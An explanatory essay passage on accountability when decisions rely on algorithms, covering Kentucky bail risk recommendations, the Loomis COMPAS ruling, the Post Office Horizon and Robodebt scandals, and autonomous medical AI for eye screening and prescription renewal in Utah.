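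From June 2011, pretrial officers and judges had to discuss the defendant's risk level, so some judges may have been reacting to a label they had not heard before rather than to the recommendation. Albright estimated how often judges already used the labels by looking at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. That figure is rough because it is a ratio of two uncertain estimates. Correcting for the other 20% puts the effect of the recommendation itself between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Since 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14 avoided money bail, this is an increase of 30% to 40%.

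Albright also checked defendants who were accused of a misdemeanour and had no risk points. Any judge would recognise them as low-risk, so a judge could hardly have learned anything new from the "low risk" label. These defendants' chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Defendants | Share avoiding money bail without the recommendation | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
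| All low and moderate scores | 31% | 15 points |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10 points |
| Misdemeanour and score of 0 | 66% | 15 points |
| At the cut-off, recommendation alone | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 points |

These effects are large for advice that a judge could reject in two words. But even after the increase from 31% to about 46%, judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

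The law increased releases by less than the bail figures might suggest. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found only a small increase, presumably in part because many defendants had already been able to pay bail. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased, and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits.

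### Was it about blame?

The results are strong evidence that recommendations do more than inform judges, but they don't show that judges were protecting themselves. The records contain the decision but not what the judge and the pretrial officer said on the phone, and even a transcript might not reveal why a judge agreed.

Other motives would produce the same pattern. A judge might follow a statute's recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because it suggests that jailing people does more harm than the judge had thought. Agreeing is also slightly less work than explaining a refusal. Albright's model excludes these possibilities by assuming that judges care only about their reputations.

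Albright cautiously calls the results "consistent with" lower liability. In a different abstract of the paper, on the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's website, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions". The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. For instance, judges in New York routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

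Interviews with 27 judges in four large American courts provide somewhat better evidence (Esthappan, 2024, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*). Several judges feared seeing their decisions in the news, and one described a local rule of thumb about staying out of tomorrow's newspaper. Another admitted citing the risk score to justify a decision that a victim opposed. When a score did not support their decision, judges would say they were ruling "despite" it. Esthappan concludes that judges mostly used scores to legitimise harsh decisions. Kentucky's experience suggests that a recommendation can also protect judges who make lenient ones.

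If blame did move in Kentucky, it moved to the legislature rather than to a machine. Suppose a judge follows the recommendation and the defendant attacks someone. The judge can point out that legislators recommended release, and legislators can reply that the judge was free to refuse. Both would be right, and the victim would still have nobody who accepted responsibility for the decision. Pilots who obey TCAS have a similar defence, but unlike the judge, they have to give up the decision to get it.

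### Judges who ignore the score

Many judges don't want this protection, or don't find the tools useful enough to use. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) reports a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other court officials in Pennsylvania about a new sentencing tool. One said, "I was elected to be a judge, not a robot," and Pruss found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool.

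Most of their reasons were more mundane. After years of public opposition, the state's sentencing commission had removed the risk scores from what judges saw. The tool only suggested ordering a further report on low- and high-risk defendants, which could take 60 days and often contained nothing a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. Some judges didn't know where to find its suggestions. This doesn't contradict Albright's findings. A judge can tell a reporter that the state recommended release, but the Pennsylvania tool made no such recommendation, so it gave judges very little protection from blame.

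Freedom to override the algorithm would be valuable if judges used it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges did so in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, for example, they estimated how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

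Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many people whom stricter judges would have jailed. The researchers could use those people's records to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done.

When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without releasing any more people. The 10% who beat the algorithm were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement, and in a survey they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less on demographic factors such as race.

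A recommendation that shields judges from blame might improve their decisions by discouraging bad overrides, but it could also discourage good ones. The benefit depends on what the recommendation is for. An algorithm may predict misconduct better than a judge, but Kentucky's cut-off also reflected the legislature's opinion about how much risk was worth accepting to keep people out of jail.

Overrides can also be unfair. Pruss reports that Kentucky judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and that this widened racial disparities. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in the same state, so the effect is still in dispute.

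### Why exposed officials adopt numbers

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued more generally that officials adopt numerical rules largely because they face outsiders who distrust them and can challenge them. Unless a profession is secure enough to ask people to trust its judgement, it prefers a procedure whose result does not seem to depend on who carries it out. Porter's examples include the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which developed strict cost-benefit calculations for its dams and waterways while powerful opponents were contesting its projects.

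Bail judges fit this description well. They decide quickly, with little information, and many have to win elections. If Porter is right, they should rely on scores most when they are most exposed. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports a similar pattern among judges seeking re-election, who became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because judges might become harsher before elections with or without a score. Laboratory studies also suggest that people can escape some blame by handing a decision to someone else.

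Porter's argument also helps explain why the same judges accept some recommendations and reject others. A number protects an official only if critics respect it. A score-based recommendation to release a man found with a loaded gun may not satisfy a frightened public, so the judge may feel safer ignoring it. The argument explains less about Pennsylvania, where some judges didn't know they had a tool.

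### *Loomis*: a score may inform but not determine

Courts have tried to keep responsibility with the judge by limiting how much a risk score can count. The leading American example is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin Supreme Court case about sentencing rather than bail. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, a commercial program, rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The sentencing judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

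Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He could not check the score's accuracy because the developer kept its method secret. The score described people like him rather than him in particular, and it took his sex into account. His point about groups was serious, because Wisconsin's own corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing under supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

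The justices upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely in the community. The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing a score must warn that the method is secret, that the score identifies high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the scores are unfair to minorities.

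These rules keep judges answerable on paper, since a named judge must still give reasons, but it is less clear that they limit the score's influence. The sentencing judge had cited the score when ruling out probation, which seems close to using it to decide whether to imprison the defendant. The justices accepted this because he had given other reasons, and he later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can check that, perhaps not even the judge. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, doubted that judges could follow the instructions, because a high score would inevitably make a minimum sentence less likely. Kentucky's recommendations support that doubt, since they changed thousands of decisions without determining any of them.

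### The case for a human judge

Even a perfectly accurate score might not give a defendant everything they are owed. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Susienka argues that a person facing the loss of their liberty is owed a decision by someone who understands what it will mean for their life. A judge who understands this recognises the defendant as a moral equal, and may feel troubled even by a correct decision. A program can do neither, so handing it the decision fails to respect the defendant's dignity, even if every expert agrees with the result. Susienka adds that applying a law to real people keeps judges asking whether the law is right, and that they may stop asking if they only report a program's output.

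One could reply that fairness matters more than feeling. Two defendants with the same history should get the same decision, and human judges often fail to provide that. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants after a defendant from another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime. Someone jailed for that reason has hardly received individual attention, even though a human made the decision. Susienka anticipates part of this reply and answers that a machine could treat everyone the same and still recognise nobody. That is true, but it doesn't help a defendant who was jailed because someone else was arrested.

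The argument for a human judge also depends on a better hearing than most defendants get. In Kentucky, the judge made the first bail decision during a phone call of a few minutes with a pretrial officer. If recognition requires a judge to take in the defendant's circumstances, having a human decide does not guarantee it. Courts would also need to give judges more time and let defendants speak. Susienka accepts that people who have suffered biased treatment may reasonably prefer a machine, and would not forbid that choice.

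The need for a human judge seems much stronger when the decision is to jail someone than when it is to release them. Kentucky has tried a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) found that the programme cut the total hours people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and there was no statistically significant change in new arrests. Few of those released would object that no judge had considered their case. A state could release people by rule and still require a judge to hear the case of anyone it might jail. Victims might object to automatic release, because judges have duties to them too and they would have no chance to argue against it before one.

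## The Post Office and Robodebt scandals: when institutions trusted the computer over people

Britain's Post Office and Australia's welfare department both treated a computer's figures as true unless the person accused could disprove them. This made their demands for money far harder to reject than a bail recommendation in Kentucky, which a judge could dismiss by saying "flight risk". The Post Office's system kept accounts and the Australian one divided people's annual income by 26, so neither was intelligent. Both produced false debts for years, and officials defended the figures long after they had reason to doubt them, as officials also did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

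### How a shortfall became a crime

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices under contract. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each transaction and worked out how much cash and stock a branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

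Software faults caused some of these shortfalls. In October 2015, for instance, a screen froze in Dalmellington, Scotland, while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The subpostmaster pressed the key several times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. The branch therefore appeared to be missing £24,000.

The contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally demanded repayment of any shortfall. Subpostmasters also had to declare balanced accounts to keep trading. Someone who could neither explain a shortfall nor repay it might sign accounts that included cash the branch didn't have. Signing such accounts is false accounting, so a software fault could lead an honest person to do something that looked like a crime.

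Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the Horizon helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, which doubled as she followed the instructions. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, and she repaid £36,000 with her neighbours' help. Helpline staff told many other callers that nobody else was having this problem.

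The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, since any organisation in England and Wales can start a private prosecution. This made it the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system* gives the public inquiry's estimates that about 1,000 people faced prosecution, only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction, and some 236 went to prison. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives a lower figure of just over 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Counts of around 700 usually omit cases brought by other public bodies.

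Subpostmasters took the blame for a system they barely controlled, much like the human operators Elish calls moral crumple zones. Investigators chose whom to accuse and juries reached verdicts, but both relied on figures from Horizon, which had no formal authority to convict anyone.

### The presumption that the computer is right

Before 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 let prosecutors use a computer-produced document as evidence only if they showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing this rule, and Parliament did so in 1999.

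The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must prove that it was working.

According to Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence*, the Law Commission noted that courts already presumed speedometers and traffic lights to be working. The Commission also gave weight to law professor Colin Tapper's view that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by entering the wrong data. The Dalmellington fault fit neither description, because the subpostmaster could see a shortfall but not its cause, and the only data entered was correct.

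In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) criticises the commission for reasoning from simple devices such as breath testers. The criticism seems right, because a technician can check a breath tester against a known sample of alcohol, but no equally simple test exists for a network of thousands of branch computers.

Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant in principle needs little evidence to rebut the presumption. But that evidence is usually inside the other side's system, and Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* makes this problem central to the case for reform.

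Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, pleaded not guilty to stealing £74,000 and blamed Horizon. She hired an expert, who repeatedly asked for data. Shortly before her trial in October 2010, Fujitsu found a fault that produced wrong balances at about 60 branches. A note about it reached the Post Office's lawyers, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

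The presumption is also misleading when prosecutors look only at cases where the computer has reported a problem. Suppose Horizon had produced a false shortfall in one monthly account out of every 10,000. The network had roughly 14,000 branches in the mid-2000s, so there would have been about 17 false shortfalls a year (14,000 × 12 / 10,000). If another 50 subpostmasters a year had stolen money, about a quarter of those under suspicion would have been innocent, even though the accounts were right 99.99% of the time.

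According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office asked for the change in the law in a response to the Law Commission's consultation and then benefited from it. The article dates that response to 1999, but it must have been earlier, because the commission reported in 1997.

Section 69 probably would not have saved many subpostmasters. Its test was not demanding, since in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that a shop's tills had been working. Fujitsu's engineers were willing to vouch for Horizon in court, and a judge might well have accepted their word. The concealed fault harmed Misra more than the presumption did, though the presumption made the fault easier to conceal.

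### Overturning the convictions

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a civil case against the Post Office. In March 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that the Post Office owed subpostmasters a duty of good faith, and that a shortfall shown in Horizon did not by itself mean they owed money. The Post Office then asked him to step down, alleging bias, but its application failed.

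In his second judgment, in December 2019, Fraser found that the version of the software in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust", that bugs had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. It settled with the claimants for about £58 million, most of which went on their legal costs.

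The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's. The judges concluded that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall as a real loss and leaving defendants to show there was none. They gave most weight to the Post Office's failures to investigate and to disclose what it knew.

Appeals were slow, and many people were too frightened or exhausted to bring one. In May 2024 Parliament quashed the remaining convictions itself through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, a very unusual step. Some lawyers objected that politicians were overruling courts and that a few guilty people would be cleared. The government accepted that risk because hundreds of innocent people might otherwise have died with a criminal record.

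The Act had quashed 611 convictions by early 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Another 174 people had not answered the government's letters about their cases. The Act left out around 100 subpostmasters prosecuted by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that reviews of those cases were behind schedule in July.

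### Who has answered and who has paid

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams heard 298 witnesses. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, covers the harm to victims and their compensation. According to Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*, Williams found that senior and junior employees knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also heard that 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them or their families, and that at least 59 others had considered suicide.

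One of the dead was Martin Griffiths, whom the Post Office had falsely blamed for £100,000 missing from his Cheshire branch. NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide* describes evidence that the Post Office paid his widow £140,000 in instalments on condition that she sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Taxpayers have funded almost all of the compensation. The Justice Gap puts payments at about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, with 1,528 people still waiting for an offer. Fujitsu has acknowledged a "moral obligation" to contribute but hasn't yet paid anything towards a bill of around £2 billion.

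Nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu has yet stood trial over the prosecutions. By May 2026, police had interviewed under caution 13 of 53 people of interest. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that police hoped to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that this could slip by up to five years unless they got more money and twice as many investigators. After such a delay, some of the events would be more than 30 years old.

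The Post Office has continued to defend older cases too. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. In a March 2026 debate, Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, complained that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was pursuing the case.

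### Reform of the presumption in 2026

The legal presumption that computers work correctly has outlasted the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence about it in January 2025. It proposed that any reform cover only material that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It put breathalyser readings in the excluded group, though a breathalyser also calculates its result.

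In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69. She returned in March with a milder version, under which courts would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the judge was satisfied that it was reliable. The Conservative front bench agreed that the presumption should go. Lord Arbuthnot cited a letter from the minister about stricter practice abroad, such as in Germany, where systems must pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. He pointed out that criminal justice still functioned there. But the government preferred to change the courts' procedural rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment.

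The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was wary of a broad change. Its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) records that members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer worked. That concern is fair, since most prosecutions now involve some computer output. The committee approved a narrower change for consultation, meant to make lawyers comply with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence.

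One of those existing laws requires prosecutors to prove that information from a person was accurate if a machine's statement depends on it. This would help a defendant if a colleague typed in the wrong figure, but not if the software counted a correct figure four times. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, did not include even the proposed change. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron had asked how an accused person could contest a system without access to it. Neither the presumption nor the proposed change provides a way to do so.

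### Robodebt and the error of averaging

Robodebt is the nickname of an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 until November 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only what employers had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

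Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the second half while earning nothing. She reports her income correctly. Her annual earnings are 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have earned A$500 in every fortnight she was on benefits and to have hidden all of it.

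The real benefit formula was more complicated, but suppose payments fall by 50 cents for each dollar of earnings above A$100 a fortnight. On earnings of A$500 a fortnight, her payment should have been A$200 lower, so she seems to owe A$2,600 over 13 fortnights, although she actually owes nothing. The department often added a 10% recovery fee, which would bring the bill to A$2,860.

Averaging gives the right answer only if earnings are steady. The table applies the same formula to her and to two people who did hide their income.

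| Person | True debt | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| On benefits for half the year, earned A$1,000 a fortnight only in the other half | A$0 | A$2,600 |
| On benefits all year, secretly earned A$500 every fortnight | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |
| On benefits all year, secretly earned A$1,000 in half the fortnights | A$5,850 | A$5,200 |

The method was a reasonable way to find cases worth checking, and officials had long used mismatches with tax records this way. A compliance officer would then ask the employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of this work, and the number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

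### Proving that you owed nothing

The department wrote to people and told them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't respond, or couldn't produce fortnightly figures, the department used the average. Some had to find payslips at least five years old from employers that had since closed. The department could have used its legal powers to demand the same records from employers and banks.

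The law required the government to show that a debt existed, but in practice Robodebt left people to disprove it, as the Post Office had done with shortfalls. Andrew Wilkie (2026), an independent member of parliament, described pensioners, students and jobseekers spending nights in fear as they tried to prove their innocence. Unlike Horizon, Robodebt's software could make the decision itself, since a person who did nothing would get a debt that no official had checked.

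Deanna Amato learned of her alleged debt when the government took her tax refund. She sued, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that the debt was unlawful. It had avoided a ruling in an earlier case by cancelling the plaintiff's debt.

A Federal Court judge later said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from 433,000 people, and that 381,000 of them had paid back A$751 million. The government refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after further evidence emerged of what officials had known, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

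### What happened to the officials

In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging was unlawful without new legislation, but the proposal went to Cabinet without that warning. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question about the change. Morrison rejected that finding.

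Holmes also referred people to other authorities for possible action. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as fines, reprimands or demotion, but the rules did not allow penalties for those who had left.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes referred to it, but reversed that decision after its own watchdog criticised how it was made. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies the six as Morrison and five officials. According to the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, investigators found in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015, Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the policy department while it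 was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017, Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government.

The NACC cleared the other four. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they had made to its investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Investigators can often get a fuller explanation if witnesses know their answers won't convict them, as the BFU did after the Überlingen collision. The families and debtors in the Robodebt case got the explanation, but the way investigators obtained it prevented criminal punishment.

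### Was anyone in charge?

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls arrangements like these "accountability sinks", in which no one a victim can reach is able to change the decision. An airline passenger with a cancelled ticket, for instance, can shout at the employee at the gate, who didn't make the policy and can't change it, while the managers who could change it never hear the complaint. Davies holds that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it.

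In both scandals, the institution had taken away the discretion of the employees who dealt with the public. The Post Office's helpline staff could not correct Horizon, and its investigators did not consider it their job to examine the software. Robodebt's first letters did not give a phone number for the staff who handled these debts.

The idea of an accountability sink is less convincing for the people at the top, because a sink is supposed to stop complaints from reaching them, and here the warnings got through. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke told the Post Office that its main expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to reveal bugs he knew about. In 2018 a law firm sent the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and officials never asked for a final version. These people had the information and the power to act on it. Their conduct better fits what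 Rubel and colleagues call agency laundering, in which someone uses a supposedly neutral process to avoid answering for a decision.

Morrison's case is harder. Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* reports that he welcomed the NACC's conclusion that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice. That is a good defence to a corruption charge, since a minister can't check every legal opinion. But he could have stopped the proposal, so on Davies's principle he is still answerable for it. If officials can blame the software and ministers can blame officials, no one accepts responsibility for wrong debts against 433,000 people, even with corruption findings against two senior officials.

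### What could have stopped them

Telling people about known faults would probably have prevented the most harm with the least effort. If the Post Office had given defendants Fujitsu's list of bugs, they would have had the evidence to rebut the presumption, and it would have mattered much less. Instead, the Post Office kept Clarke's advice from people already convicted, whose lawyers first saw the advice in 2020.

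Subpostmasters also had no independent body that could examine a disputed shortfall before the Post Office suspended them, and once suspended, they usually lost access to the branch's records. Australians could appeal to a tribunal that had the power to cancel a debt. In 2017 one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in five cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The rulings were not published, and the department did not appeal them but kept sending the same letters to everyone else. Davies's definition therefore needs refining, because an appeal that corrects only one person's debt can leave the error in place, and may even help it persist by removing the people most likely to fight it.

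Both systems therefore needed an official who could look across all the cases and stop the system. California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways within a week of a few incidents in which nobody was hurt. No regulator had that power over the Post Office's use of Horizon. Australia's closest equivalent in 2017 was the Ombudsman, who could investigate and make recommendations but could not order the department to stop. Wilson misled the Ombudsman's investigation, ministers cited the resulting report to defend the scheme, and Robodebt continued for another two and a half years. Kate Chaney's *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) calls for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government, almost three years after Holmes recommended a new legal framework for them.

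## Medicine: AI that screens eyes and renews prescriptions

Victims of Horizon and Robodebt struggled to find anyone accountable for a wrong figure. Medicine tries to avoid this by making a named, licensed person responsible for important decisions. Two American AI systems now act, or are meant to act, without such a person making the decision. One checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, and the other renews prescriptions in Utah.

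### What a medical licence does

Each American state decides who may practise medicine, and practising without a licence is a crime. A state can investigate doctors' decisions and suspend or revoke their licence. The law therefore gives authority over medical decisions only to people the state can hold accountable for them.

An injured patient can also sue for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The test is whether the doctor met the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would have done.

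Most doctors carry malpractice insurance, which covers damages and legal fees, but a payment made on a doctor's behalf still goes on the doctor's record. The insurer must report it to a federal database, which hospitals must check before letting a doctor practise there. If the claim names only a company, the payment doesn't appear on any doctor's record.

Software doesn't fit this system well. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the states license people. A program that makes a diagnosis or renews a prescription by itself is arguably a device doing a licensed person's job.

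### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. Patients should have regular eye examinations, but many don't. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Its maker, founded by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, is now called Digital Diagnostics, and the product is called LumineticsCore.

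A staff member at an ordinary doctor's office photographs both of the patient's eyes. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough, then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should return in 12 months. It doesn't choose a treatment or look for other eye diseases, and the FDA authorised it only for adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy.

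*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the system on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, which specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded. Before the trial, the company froze the software and the investigators required it to detect more than 85% of cases and clear more than 82.5% of patients without the disease.

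The trial produced usable results from both methods for 819 patients.

| | Reading centre found the disease | Reading centre did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Software said to see a specialist** | 173 | 65 |
| **Software said to return in a year** | 25 | 556 |

The software therefore caught 87% of cases and correctly cleared 90% of patients without the disease. About one in 23 of the people it cleared had the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found between 33% and 73% of cases by a similar standard.

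Abràmoff had a financial interest in the result, although the outside graders and fixed pass marks reduced the risk of bias. The trial didn't measure whether anyone kept their sight. In a later trial of 164 young people with diabetes by Wolf and colleagues (2024), everyone offered the automated test at their clinic completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

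Unlike the machines in Matthias's argument, IDx-DR doesn't learn during use, and its maker has a measured error rate to show an insurer.

### The maker's promise to accept liability

The company said that it would accept liability for the system's diagnoses and that it carried malpractice insurance. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (Abràmoff, Tobey and Char, 2020) defends this arrangement on the grounds that a family doctor who uses the system generally can't read retinal photographs, and so shouldn't be liable for a reading they could not have made or checked. The paper limits the maker's liability to harm from the system's output when a clinic uses the system properly and for its authorised purpose.

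The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation, took the same position in 2019. Its policy is that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and must accept it, for instance by carrying insurance and writing it into their contracts. The AMA's members benefit because the policy moves lawsuits away from them, but the reasoning is sound. Unlike a family doctor, the developer can change the software and spread the cost of mistakes over every test it sells.

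The company's promise to accept liability helps the doctor more than the patient. A clinic is still responsible if it tests someone who already has retinopathy or loses the referral. To get compensation, a patient whose disease the software misses, like the 25 in the trial who got a false all-clear, might still have to prove that the product was defective or that somebody was careless. The device may be working as intended even when it misses a case, since its published results show that it misses about one in eight. No-fault compensation would cover patients like these, but the company hasn't offered it.

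### Utah lets a program renew prescriptions

Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that answers medical questions and offers video visits with doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules so that companies can test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms of Doctronic's test. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the state announced the pilot in January 2026.

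A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The program checks the photo against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. It then either sends a pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine or change a dose. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

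The pilot covers about 190 medicines, including common treatments for high blood pressure, asthma and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the pilot excludes controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone that doctors normally adjust using blood tests, and the memorandum proposed requiring current laboratory results before the program renews certain blood thinners.

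The plan reduces human review in three phases. Under the agreement, a doctor checks renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, and renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Becker's, citing Politico, reports a stricter first phase, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The state's list has nine classes, so that would mean 2,250 checks in advance. If the limit is 250 patients overall, the first phase might include very few people taking blood thinners.

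### What Utah waived and what it kept

Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division promised not to treat the program's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promised not to discipline a doctor who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be the named prescriber. Civil liability remains in place, so anyone harmed can still sue the company, which must also cover claims against the licensing division and the AI office.

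A prescription can carry the name of a doctor who didn't make the decision and won't answer to the licensing division for it. That spares the doctor from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over. But a patient who sees that name on the label would reasonably assume the doctor had considered their case. The doctor who first prescribed the medicine may also not know about the renewal. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, although the renewal appears in the Surescripts prescription network.

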